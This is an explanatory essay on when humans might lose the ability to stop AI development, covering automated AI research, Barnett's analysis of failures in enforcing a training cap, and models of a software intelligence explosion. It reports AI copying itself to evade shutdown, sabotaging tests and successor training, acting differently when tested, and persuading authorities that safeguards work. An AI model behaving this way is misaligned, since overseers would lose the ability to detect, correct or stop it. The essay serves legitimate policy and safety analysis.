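# Points of no return below superintelligence: automated AI research and AI that cannot be stopped

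## What a point of no return is and why it might come before superintelligence

In writing about AI risk, a point of no return is the time after which people can do little to prevent a bad outcome, even if the outcome itself comes years later. Most of these writers have in mind a loss of human control over AI systems, with consequences up to human extinction. Many proposals for preventing it draw their line at superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

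A ban of this kind helps only if people can still enforce it when superintelligence comes within reach. Several writers doubt that they could, because weaker systems might by then have sped up AI research beyond anyone's ability to keep pace or become impossible to stop.

### The basic terms

Developers train an AI model by running enormous amounts of data through a program on thousands of chips and adjusting billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the program performs well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware than training. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors to train and only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the power to restrain AI. Barnett puts the weights of the best openly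 available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Because of this gap, stopping a dangerous model is much easier before training than after it, and a company that has just finished training has enough hardware to run a great many copies at once. Leading developers now employ thousands of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a single leading developer could already power the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI systems reached expert level at about today's running costs.

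Automated AI research is AI doing the scientific and engineering work that improves AI. That work includes thinking up and ranking ideas, writing code and analyzing experiments, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) treats its automation as a matter of degree, from a tool that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper presenting an open model for mathematics and search, divides the range into five levels:

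| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with individual steps | Direct and carry out the work |
| 2 | Executes a fixed procedure | Specify the procedure and handle exceptions |
| 3 | Manages and adapts routine work | Approve consequential decisions |
| 4 | Plans, executes and revises on its own | Set the objectives and limits |
| 5 | Also chooses the objectives and coordinates the whole | Give no routine direction |

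The top level is a reference point, and nobody in the paper claims to have reached it. The project's tasks fell between levels 2 and 4, so describing a whole laboratory with a single number would be misleading.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) instead distinguish between handing AI the work, the review of the work, and the decisions. They read company disclosures as showing that AI now does most of the work and much of the review, while senior staff still set the direction and decide what to train and release. This division is more useful for thinking about a point of no return, because a company could automate nearly all its coding and still keep the power to halt a project, giving up that power only when it hands over the decisions.

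Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Some writers use the phrase interchangeably with automated AI research, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) does, but machines may do much of the research without the loop ever sustaining itself. The idea dates back at least to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

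Good's argument starts from a machine that is already superintelligent. In the current version, a system that is good at AI research could start the loop even if it were mediocre at much else. Chan and colleagues call the result an "intelligence explosion", meaning AI-driven progress that packs years of advances into months or less. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which researchers try to model mathematically.

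In rule-making, a threshold is a stated level of capability or speed at which a rule or precaution takes effect. A buffer is the margin between the level at which development must stop and the level thought dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, defends conservative limits because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. The treaty would have the world stop before building certain systems, including AI that can substantially automate AI development.

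### The date that matters

The modern argument about timing comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In 2020 he was trying to work out how people who want to reduce the risk from AI should plan their careers. He argued in *The date of AI Takeover* that their deadline is the day they lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, which could come years before an AI takeover, when AI systems hold political control of the world. He credited the philosopher Toby Ord with the same thought about catastrophes in general. The effects of climate change, for instance, lag so far behind their causes that the time for action may end long before the damage arrives.

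Kokotajlo gave three examples. In the first, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent but not yet released it. Nobody knows how to align it (make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend). Competitors will soon build and release their own version, and too little time remains to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned system will be strong enough to oppose the one they release. The AI might take years to conquer the world, but nothing people do in those years would change the result.

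In this example, the point of no return comes before takeover but not before superintelligence, since a superhuman system already exists. The other two examples place it before superintelligence.

In one of them, many weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy. Their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for making them safe, and they earn so much money that any attempt to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power meets overwhelming political opposition. No single system is dangerous enough to alarm anyone. People look back and wish they had built a political movement when the opposition was weaker.

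The remaining example has the least support of the three. In it, AI is still not very capable except at persuasion, but propaganda has become so effective, and public life so tribal, that governments and AI companies can no longer consider a hard new problem fairly. Kokotajlo himself did not expect anything this extreme. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) predicted gradual progress and improving defenses, with a deterioration of public reasoning "but not a massive one." The same reasoning would also have predicted points of no return from radio and television, which both changed persuasion enormously.

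Later that year Kokotajlo extended the argument to economic growth, which many forecasters then used to measure AI's impact. They defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow several times faster, and a slow transition as one in which output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. On this view, people would see trouble coming in the growth statistics. *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* replies that faster growth and a point of no return are both effects of AI capabilities, but perhaps of different capabilities, and that each follows its cause after a different delay. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that the capabilities and the delays match.

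He gave reasons to think that economic growth might be the slower of the two. Speeding up a whole economy means automating a large share of jobs, so the AI must be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and then somebody has to design products and build factories. Political influence requires none of this. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction without affecting the growth figures. An unaligned system could do enough by helping to persuade the authorities that existing safeguards work and that the critics are paranoid, which many respected people would be saying anyway. It would not have to seize anything. In another of his scenarios, which anticipates the present debate about automated research, research tools improve each other so quickly that by the time one generation has raised growth, a later and far more dangerous one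 already exists.

Kokotajlo used European colonial conquest as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans. World output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. The decisive period for the conquered peoples had therefore passed before any economist could have seen it in world output. Kokotajlo warned against leaning on the analogy, and he conceded that the point of no return could equally come with the acceleration in growth or years after it. He also considered the objection that there are far more ways for AI to be useful than to be ruinous, so some growth should show first. He answered that raising growth might require automating something like 30% of human tasks, and that by then at least one of the ruinous abilities could well be among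 them.

The 30% figure is a guess, and the argument rests on uncertainty. It shows that growth is an unreliable warning sign, but not which event comes first. That is still useful because it removes the most comfortable reason for waiting, which is the belief that growth will give warning in time.

### Two candidates for the earlier line

Kokotajlo's examples are broad scenarios about the world. Recent work has tried to identify particular AI abilities that would mark a point of no return. The two main candidates are the ability to automate AI research and the ability to keep humans from stopping the AI.

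One point of no return is AI that can greatly speed up AI research. Such a system might be harmless in itself, unable to build a weapon and not prone to deception. Barnett nonetheless counts it as "catastrophically dangerous", because it can help to produce systems that are. He reasons that it would make restrictions on AI development less effective. Limits on training work because training needs large clusters of chips, which inspectors can find. But a model that does research can discover more efficient methods using only inference, and those methods reduce the number of chips needed for the next dangerous model. Rules aimed at human researchers also become less effective once software does the research.

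Chan and colleagues add that governments would have less time to coordinate, and that defenses that depend on the physical world would fall behind. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into each person. As people take less part in research, they would also lose the expertise to notice what is going wrong. Pistillo and colleagues describe how an unnoticed problem could become permanent. A misaligned system that works inside a company could influence the training of its successor and sabotage the tests meant to catch the problem, so that each generation inherits the fault and is better able to hide it. They stress that this danger does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

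Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both said that we are at the "event horizon" of the singularity, a reference to the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can return. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman disagrees. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he argues that existing self-improving programs refine parts of their own machinery toward objectives that people supply. He asks what objective could have led an optimizing program to calculus or quantum mechanics, and compares the task to creating life from chemicals, where scientists can make many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another. He expects people to keep making the major improvements in AI for the foreseeable future.

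Klainerman's objection concerns a process that runs without people and reaches new conceptual frameworks. The proposed point of no return requires much less. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and ordinary engineering, done much faster, could shorten the time available for oversight without any new conceptual frameworks. His objection bears on how far the acceleration would go, but it mostly doesn't address the weaker claim that research could become too fast for people to supervise.

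The other candidate is AI that nobody can stop. In an essay debated on the online forum LessWrong, Gabriel Alfour distinguishes between a hard and a soft point of no return. The hard point comes when AI systems are capable enough to prevent people from turning them off, for instance by copying themselves to computers their makers do not control. The soft point comes when people could still turn them off but won't, because the systems have become too entangled with the economy, the military, international rivalry or even users' romantic lives. Alfour thinks the soft point is underrated, about as difficult to recover from as the hard one, and likely to arrive first.

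One reader replied that the soft point of no return had clearly already arrived. Another recalled that OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in 2025 and then brought it back for paying customers because the public liked it. The episode is weak evidence of a soft point, because restoring a popular product is a commercial choice and shows little about what a government could do in an emergency. The second reader placed the real point of no return at the moment when even the elites can no longer discover that an AI system is misaligned, or can no longer act on the discovery.

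A failure to discover the problem falls between hard and soft. People may have the power and the will to stop a dangerous system but fail to do so because they don't know it is dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues point out that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior, and that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

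Either candidate could occur without the other. A capable automated researcher might run on one company's servers and shut down on command, while a program that spreads from computer to computer might be unable to do research. In practice, though, the first can produce the soft form of the second. A research process moves only as fast as its slowest stage. If people account for a tenth of the working time, even infinitely fast machines can make the whole process at most ten times faster. If people account for a twentieth, the limit is twenty times. Each step that removes people therefore adds more speed than the one before. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its Claude systems spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A company in a race will see that delay as a disadvantage, and the greater the disadvantage, the harder it becomes to pause altogether.

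### Whether any such point exists

Influence over the future may drain away slowly, with no moment at which it runs out. Kokotajlo allowed for this in his original post, and even for the possibility that the decline had begun years before. A commenter under *The date of AI Takeover* on LessWrong thought this concession undid the concept. The commenter argued that the point at which it becomes too late to stop a falling one-kilogram ball from hitting the ground depends on the net used to catch it. The ball gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second, so a net that can absorb 49 kg·m/s will catch it up to five seconds into its fall, and a net twice as strong up to ten. By the same logic, the commenter went on, a pessimist should conclude that most of the chances have already gone, some when OpenAI opened and some in 1960, when Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, did not drop everything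 to work on the problem.

Kokotajlo answered that he had always meant the point of no return relative to a particular group and the influence it has now. Whatever people could have done in 1960, the date that matters to a group today is when it loses most of its remaining influence. Still, the criticism seems to have influenced him, since in 2022 he published a post titled "Replacement for PONR concept" (PONR is his abbreviation for point of no return). His more recent policy plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, sets out a way to delay superintelligence, and so assumes that some influence remains.

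A point of no return is better defined by the tool a government relies on. If a government relies on limiting training, the point comes when somebody trains a model too dangerous to run, because the weights can be copied and no one can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. If it relies on regulating human researchers, the point comes when software can replace them. There are therefore several points of no return, each definite enough to plan around even if nobody can say when it will come.

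Gradual change can also have an abrupt effect. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, uses the example of a nuclear chain reaction. As uranium is added bit by bit, the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces rises from just below one to just above it. Once it passes one, a reaction that would have died out keeps growing instead. Automated research could behave the same way, because its output also drives further research. The analogy shows only that such a pattern is possible, and the page acknowledges that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are.

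Barnett concludes from that ignorance that governments should act early and keep their options open, because people may not learn that they have passed a threshold until afterwards. On its own, this advice sets no limit on how early to act, and it would have justified a halt in 1960 as readily as today. It becomes more definite when applied to a particular tool. Governments should then act while the tool still works, with a margin for error about when it will fail.

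### Whether lost political will can return

A separate objection is that the soft point of no return is misnamed, because political will can change. A government that refuses to restrain AI this year may change its mind after an election, a wave of unemployment or an accident.

Events in September 2026 support the objection. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence at the risk of human extinction. By Klainerman's account, Coxon's posts drew more than 170 million views within days, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, and politicians began to discuss aggressive federal oversight. Klainerman has no sympathy with the alarm, so he has little reason to exaggerate it. Concern can return within a week, but binding restraint takes longer. OpenAI announced an AI solution to the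 Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, on the day of the warning and kept up its pace afterwards.

Alfour's defense is that he meant a condition in which AI interests have captured so many institutions that no independent will to govern is left, which is more serious than a temporary loss of political will. That condition would be permanent, but while it was happening it would look much like an ordinary period of indifference.

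A stronger defense comes from Barnett's ratings of how hard various developments would be to undo. He judges the political influence of AI companies to be reversible, society's dependence on AI difficult to reverse, and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to undo. These are one researcher's judgments, and the first two are hard to reconcile with Alfour's view that soft and hard points are about equally final. They suggest a different reason to worry about the soft point, which is that something irreversible may happen before political will returns. If AI progress is slow, a two-year lapse in political attention might do little harm. If automated research produces several years' worth of progress in that time, a government could regain the will to act and find that the model it wanted to prevent already exists in copies it cannot trace.

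## How governments could lose the ability to stop AI development

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks whether the major governments could still stop AI development if they became convinced that it was too dangerous. He thinks they can keep that ability if they prepare soon, but that they will otherwise lose it because of several current trends. His paper, the fullest analysis of the question so far, links each possible loss to a particular means of control, so a reader can test the steps separately.

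### A cap on training

Barnett assumes a system of control based on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty he co-wrote. States would forbid any training run that used more than a set amount of computation. To enforce this cap, they would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track chip production so that new chips went only there, and inspect each other. They would also restrict research that undermines the cap, such as work on more efficient algorithms. People could keep using existing AI systems, because Barnett does not consider any of them catastrophically dangerous.

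He describes 15 ways in which such a system could become unworkable, sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to undo:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | States lose track of existing chips; states lose track of new chips | |
| Erosion of the cap | | Training spreads across many small sites; limits on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training |
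| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; its weights get out; a model that can run itself gets out |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between states change | |

Everything in the last column is information, either a method that researchers have learned or a model that somebody can copy. In the table, chips and political arrangements are easier to get back under control, but Barnett writes in the text that wide proliferation of hardware might be effectively irreversible.

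For now, most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Inspectors could find most of the hardware, but the untracked remainder might be enough for one large training run. Smugglers leave no formal records, and a government that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile chips beforehand. Even an honest government would have to convince its rivals that it had no chips hidden at its military sites. If someone learned to fool the monitoring equipment, states could fall back on cruder methods. As a last resort, they could switch off the chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that the power was off, but they would lose the useful work the chips were doing.

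The cap would also weaken over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 33,000 a year from now at the low rate, or about 1,700 at the high rate. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap and monitoring smaller clusters, and if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, the system would fail. Developers might also learn to train one model across many small clusters, each of them legal. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Some current models also become more capable when they run for longer on a problem, which a cap on training would not limit.

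Barnett also maps which of these failures lead to others. If limits on research fail, the other three kinds of erosion can follow. Each of those three can lead directly to somebody training a catastrophically dangerous model, as can each of the three failures of hardware control. A failure labeled "reversible" can therefore have lasting consequences. For example, if monitoring breaks down for a year, governments can repair it, but they can't undo a model that somebody trained during that year.

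### Why a harmless AI researcher counts as dangerous

Barnett considers any system that could substantially help develop a catastrophic one to be catastrophically dangerous itself. The same applies to any system that somebody could modify to cause a catastrophe or to help develop a catastrophic system.

Training an AI model requires more coordination between chips than running it (inference). Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026), a paper on how to connect AI chips. During training, these chips have to keep combining their adjustments to a single set of weights. Copies of a finished model can answer separate requests without communicating with each other, so an owner can spread them across many small sites.

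One copy can run on a few chips, though the number depends on the setup. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has about seven times as many parameters as the Llama model, and anyone can download it. The chipmaker AMD ran it on eight chips, without aiming for peak performance, while Moonshot recommends at least 64. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, 快刀青衣 (2026) estimates that the hardware for Moonshot's recommended setup would cost about 17 million yuan (more than $2 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts. A medium-sized company could easily afford this, but a household could not.

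Once a dangerous model exists, a government has to watch small clusters as well as large ones to keep people from using it. It could instead order the developer to delete the weights, but the developer could not prove to a rival state that it had done so. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips, and engineers save intermediate versions throughout. Even tamper-proof logs would not prove that the weights were gone, because an attacker might still reconstruct them from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer would find this reconstruction easier than any outsider would, because it controls the machines.

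Software engineers face a similar problem when they delete data, because someone has to prove that no copy exists anywhere. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) presents a method for removing the influence of particular training examples from a language model, but cautions that erasing records from one store does not show that they are gone from every backup and checkpoint.

The limits on research would fail next. Relatively few people can advance the frontier of AI today, so inspectors could keep track of them, interview them regularly and notice if a government drew many of them into a secret program. If a government had a model that did their work, it could run the program without recruiting anyone, and inspectors would lose that warning sign.

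That research would then gradually make the cap less effective, without the original model harming anyone, until a developer could train a directly dangerous model below the legal limit or on a cluster too small to monitor.

### What the argument takes for granted

The first two groups in the table describe how a cap on training fails, so they apply only to governments that rely on one. A government that relied on lawsuits against AI companies would lose little if chips became untraceable. Barnett also concedes that his analysis matters less to governments that are content with a lower level of safety. The steps about copying and deletion apply more widely, since no court can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

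It is less clear whether unverifiable deletion rules out an agreement. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense and security outlet, compares the problem to the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s. The American and Soviet governments disagreed over how many inspections were enough, and each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty it would accept. They eventually signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection. Governments can therefore agree without perfect verification, but in that case they did so by excluding what they could not check. An AI treaty that excluded hidden copies of a dangerous model would not cover the main danger.

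Barnett's argument is weakest where it moves from a few chips to rapid research. A rack of smuggled chips can run an automated researcher, but speeding up a whole field takes an enormous number of copies working at once, plus chips to test their ideas. That requires large data centers, which inspectors would already be watching. Barnett suggests that models that gain ability by running for longer might reach dangerous amounts of running time only on large, monitored clusters, but he does not apply this point to automated research.

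He could answer that the monitors' job would become much harder. Under the cap, they have to distinguish training from inference. Once an automated researcher exists, they would have to distinguish forbidden inference from permitted inference, or verify that every chip ran only approved models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. This is a good reply for states and large companies, but it does little to show that a smuggler with one rack could set off an explosion of research.

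### Whether partial automation is enough

Barnett's definition sets no minimum, so a system could help "substantially" with AI research while falling far short of replacing the staff. Models that anyone can download already do some of this work. According to *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026), Kimi K3, working on its own, took less than 24 hours to optimize four of the low-level programs that run on AI chips, cutting the running time of one by 55% and of another by 74%. In a separate 48-hour run, it designed a prototype of a small inference chip.

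Barnett must have in mind a higher degree of automation than existed in June 2026, when he published the paper, but he does not say how high. AI was already writing most of the code at the companies that build it, and he would let people keep using the systems that existed then. Read literally, the definition might already include K3, which would put the point of no return in the past.

The steps of his argument also take effect at different degrees of automation. Weights are equally easy to copy and hard to delete whatever the model can do. The cap becomes less effective in proportion to how much AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. K3's optimizations are a mild case, because they let a small cluster do the same work in less time but do not reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous model, which is what the cap limits. Rules for human researchers should remain effective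 the longest, since inspectors can interview the experts as long as a project still needs a few to direct it. Partial automation is therefore enough to weaken the system, but the abrupt failure that Barnett describes would require nearly full automation.

### How quickly the point would spread

If the first automated researcher stayed on one company's servers, a government might contain it by guarding a few buildings. That would no longer work once another developer published the weights of an equally good one. Barnett has support on this point from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which does not campaign for a halt. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the release of a model with dangerous capabilities as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Users can remove the model's safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor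 them.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones run from about two months to ten:

- On a general index of ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4. The gap had grown to 93 days by December 3. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.
- The research group Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.
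- In cybersecurity, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure for Epoch AI in October.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and at 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers of open models may be tuning them to the questions they can see.

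None of these figures measures AI research directly. They also count from the day a closed model became public, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This matters because a company with a working automated researcher would have good reason to keep it private, and might use it to extend its lead. AISI does not predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

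Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks open models will remain in "perpetual catch-up" with the best closed ones. If a danger begins at a fixed level of ability, that lag only delays it, because open models that are always six months behind would still reach that level half a year after the closed ones.

A developer can decline to publish weights and a government can forbid it, so the lag between the best models and open-weight ones is the time available for a decision. A few months is very little if the United States and China have to agree. Without a decision to prevent publication, any state or company with a large data center could have an automated researcher within a year of the first, if recent lags held. Everyone else would have the weights too, but not the hardware to run many copies. That obstacle may not last. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an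 August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year or less.

### When stopping becomes politically impossible

Everything so far assumes that governments want to stop AI development. Barnett's last group of pathways covers ways they might be unable to act on that wish, or might never have it.

Dependence on AI is a limited obstacle to a cap on training more powerful models, because a hospital or an army could keep the models it already relies on. The immediate losers would be investors, who have paid for data centers on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, though, governments have to control inference as well, which affects the systems that people use every day. In Barnett's map of causes, dependence makes the development or release of a dangerous model harder to deal with.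 A government that waits until then might be paralyzed by a level of dependence that it could have tolerated earlier.

Public enthusiasm could have a similar effect. People may come to value AI for medical advances or companionship, and companies can promise future benefits. Barnett acknowledges that job losses and criminal misuse could turn opinion against AI. He does not estimate whether enthusiasm or opposition will prove stronger, or say how much dependence would be too much.

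He expects AI companies to resist restraint because their leaders tend to believe in the technology and stand to gain enormously from it. He cites a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen that one in four federal lobbyists in the United States now works on AI. Companies could also use their own models to sway the public. In one case he cites, an AI company appears to have funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics. Even so, he rates company influence as reversible, presumably because legislatures have reined in powerful industries before.

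Restraint would also have to be international, since a dangerous model built anywhere would threaten everyone. Barnett doubts that world leaders would accept intrusive inspections today, but he thinks they might later. He cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. A war between the United States and China would be much harder to recover from, because it would break the diplomatic channels that an agreement needs and give both sides a reason to build more powerful AI as fast as they could.

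### Acting early without knowing where the line is

Barnett advises acting early because nobody can say much about where these points of no return lie. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Nobody knows what a model will be able to do until it has been trained.

MIRI favored a halt long before the paper. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers, calls an eventual halt the best way to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that work goes further, saying that the only course without an unacceptable risk is to build an "off switch" for AI development and then, most likely, to use it for a long time. MIRI therefore has an interest in concluding that governments can still stop AI development but are losing the ability to do so, since that would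 make a halt both possible and urgent.

That is a reason to be careful with the parts of the paper that rest on judgment. Barnett does not explain how he rated reversibility, and the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, the factor of 60, comes from a MIRI colleague. Barnett also lists only ways governments could lose control, although they might gain some too. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, is more hopeful. It outlines workable ways to check compliance with AI agreements, though there are technical and political barriers to checking some activities, and finds that research now could make later agreements cheaper and easier to accept. Barnett's claims about copying and hardware deserve more confidence, because AISI and the chipmakers' own figures support them independently.

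Barnett asks governments to take steps now that fall well short of a halt. They would track chips, keep chip production concentrated in few places, develop ways to monitor data centers, require AI companies to report on their systems' abilities, and open talks between the United States and China. A government that doubted the danger could still want these powers for ordinary national security reasons. Barnett calls the costs relatively small but does not estimate them, and some would fall on small buyers, who might have to rent computing power instead of owning chips. The case for acting quickly is strongest for chip tracking, because registering a new chip at the factory is much easier than tracing it after it is sold.

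## What mathematical models say about AI research that speeds itself up

Barnett assumes that an automated researcher would find better algorithms fast enough to undermine a cap on training, but does not calculate how fast. Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into progress, and several groups have recently applied it to AI to work out whether progress would speed up or fade once AI does the research.

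Most of these models hold the amount of computing hardware fixed, because adding new chips takes years of manufacturing and construction. They therefore describe a software intelligence explosion, driven by better software alone.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues use a simple version of the equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, roughly how much a developer can get out of a given stock of chips, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is the amount of research labor, human or artificial. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

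Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate as A^(−β) × E^λ. If β is 1 and the staff is fixed, the growth rate halves every time software quality doubles. A laboratory that wants to maintain that growth rate has to keep hiring, as researchers in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have found.

Under full automation, AI models do the research. A developer that halves the computation needed to run a model can run twice as many copies on the same chips, so better software means more researchers. Chan and colleagues therefore make E proportional to A. They do the same for improvements that make models smarter rather than reduce the computation they need, but concede that this is questionable because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is equivalent to.

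The growth rate then becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and each doubling of quality takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. If r is exactly 1, quality grows at a steady exponential rate.

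Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that the same pattern appears in population history. The human population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, because more people meant more farmers and more ideas about farming. They add that r must eventually fall below 1 as a system nears its physical limits, so any such acceleration is only the early part of an S-shaped curve.

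### Two worked cases

For their main example, Chan and colleagues average published estimates from three fields of AI and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, the recent pace at which better software has been halving the computation needed for training. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Reaching ten times the original pace takes about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and add up the times:

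4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

With illustrative values of λ = 0.70 and β = 1.00 instead, r is 0.70, which is well within the range of published estimates. Each doubling then takes about 1.23 times as long as the last, and the same nine doublings take about 107 months, or nearly nine years.

| | Accelerating (r ≈ 1.39) | Steady (r = 1) | Fading (r = 0.70) |
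|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | about half a month | 4.5 months | about 24 months |
| All nine | about 17 months | 40.5 months | about 107 months |

Over the first 17 months, software improves 512-fold in the accelerating case and about eightfold in the fading one. But the two cases differ by only two months at the second doubling, so an observer would have little early evidence of which case applied.

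The tenfold figure also depends on the individual values of λ and β, not just on r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas in most other models of this kind λ is at most 1. Halving both λ and β would leave r unchanged, but reaching a tenfold pace would take about 32 months instead of 17.

But the example starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed when research is automated. Suppose automation multiplied research labor by 100 overnight. In the equation, even the fading case would then begin at about 25 times today's pace, and software would have to improve about 46,000-fold before progress slowed to today's pace. This calculation ignores every practical bottleneck, but it shows that an r below 1 would not by itself keep AI research at a manageable speed.

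### How well anyone knows r

The estimates that Chan and colleagues averaged come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an Epoch AI article. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort and compared it with estimates of how quickly software had improved. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide, and only the one for language models (1.07 to 3.21) lies entirely above 1. The intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

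Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. Language models draw a good deal on computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on how fast OpenAI's staff and computing budget grew between 2022 and 2025. Their inputs give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. This method leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise the estimate.

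Other errors could make these estimates of r too high or too low. Software and computing power grew together in the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from bigger clusters. Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower when the number of chips is fixed. But r could also be higher than estimated. Most estimates cover only a model's initial training and miss later improvements, such as teaching it to use tools. They also treat researchers as interchangeable, although a genius may do work that no number of mediocre researchers could.

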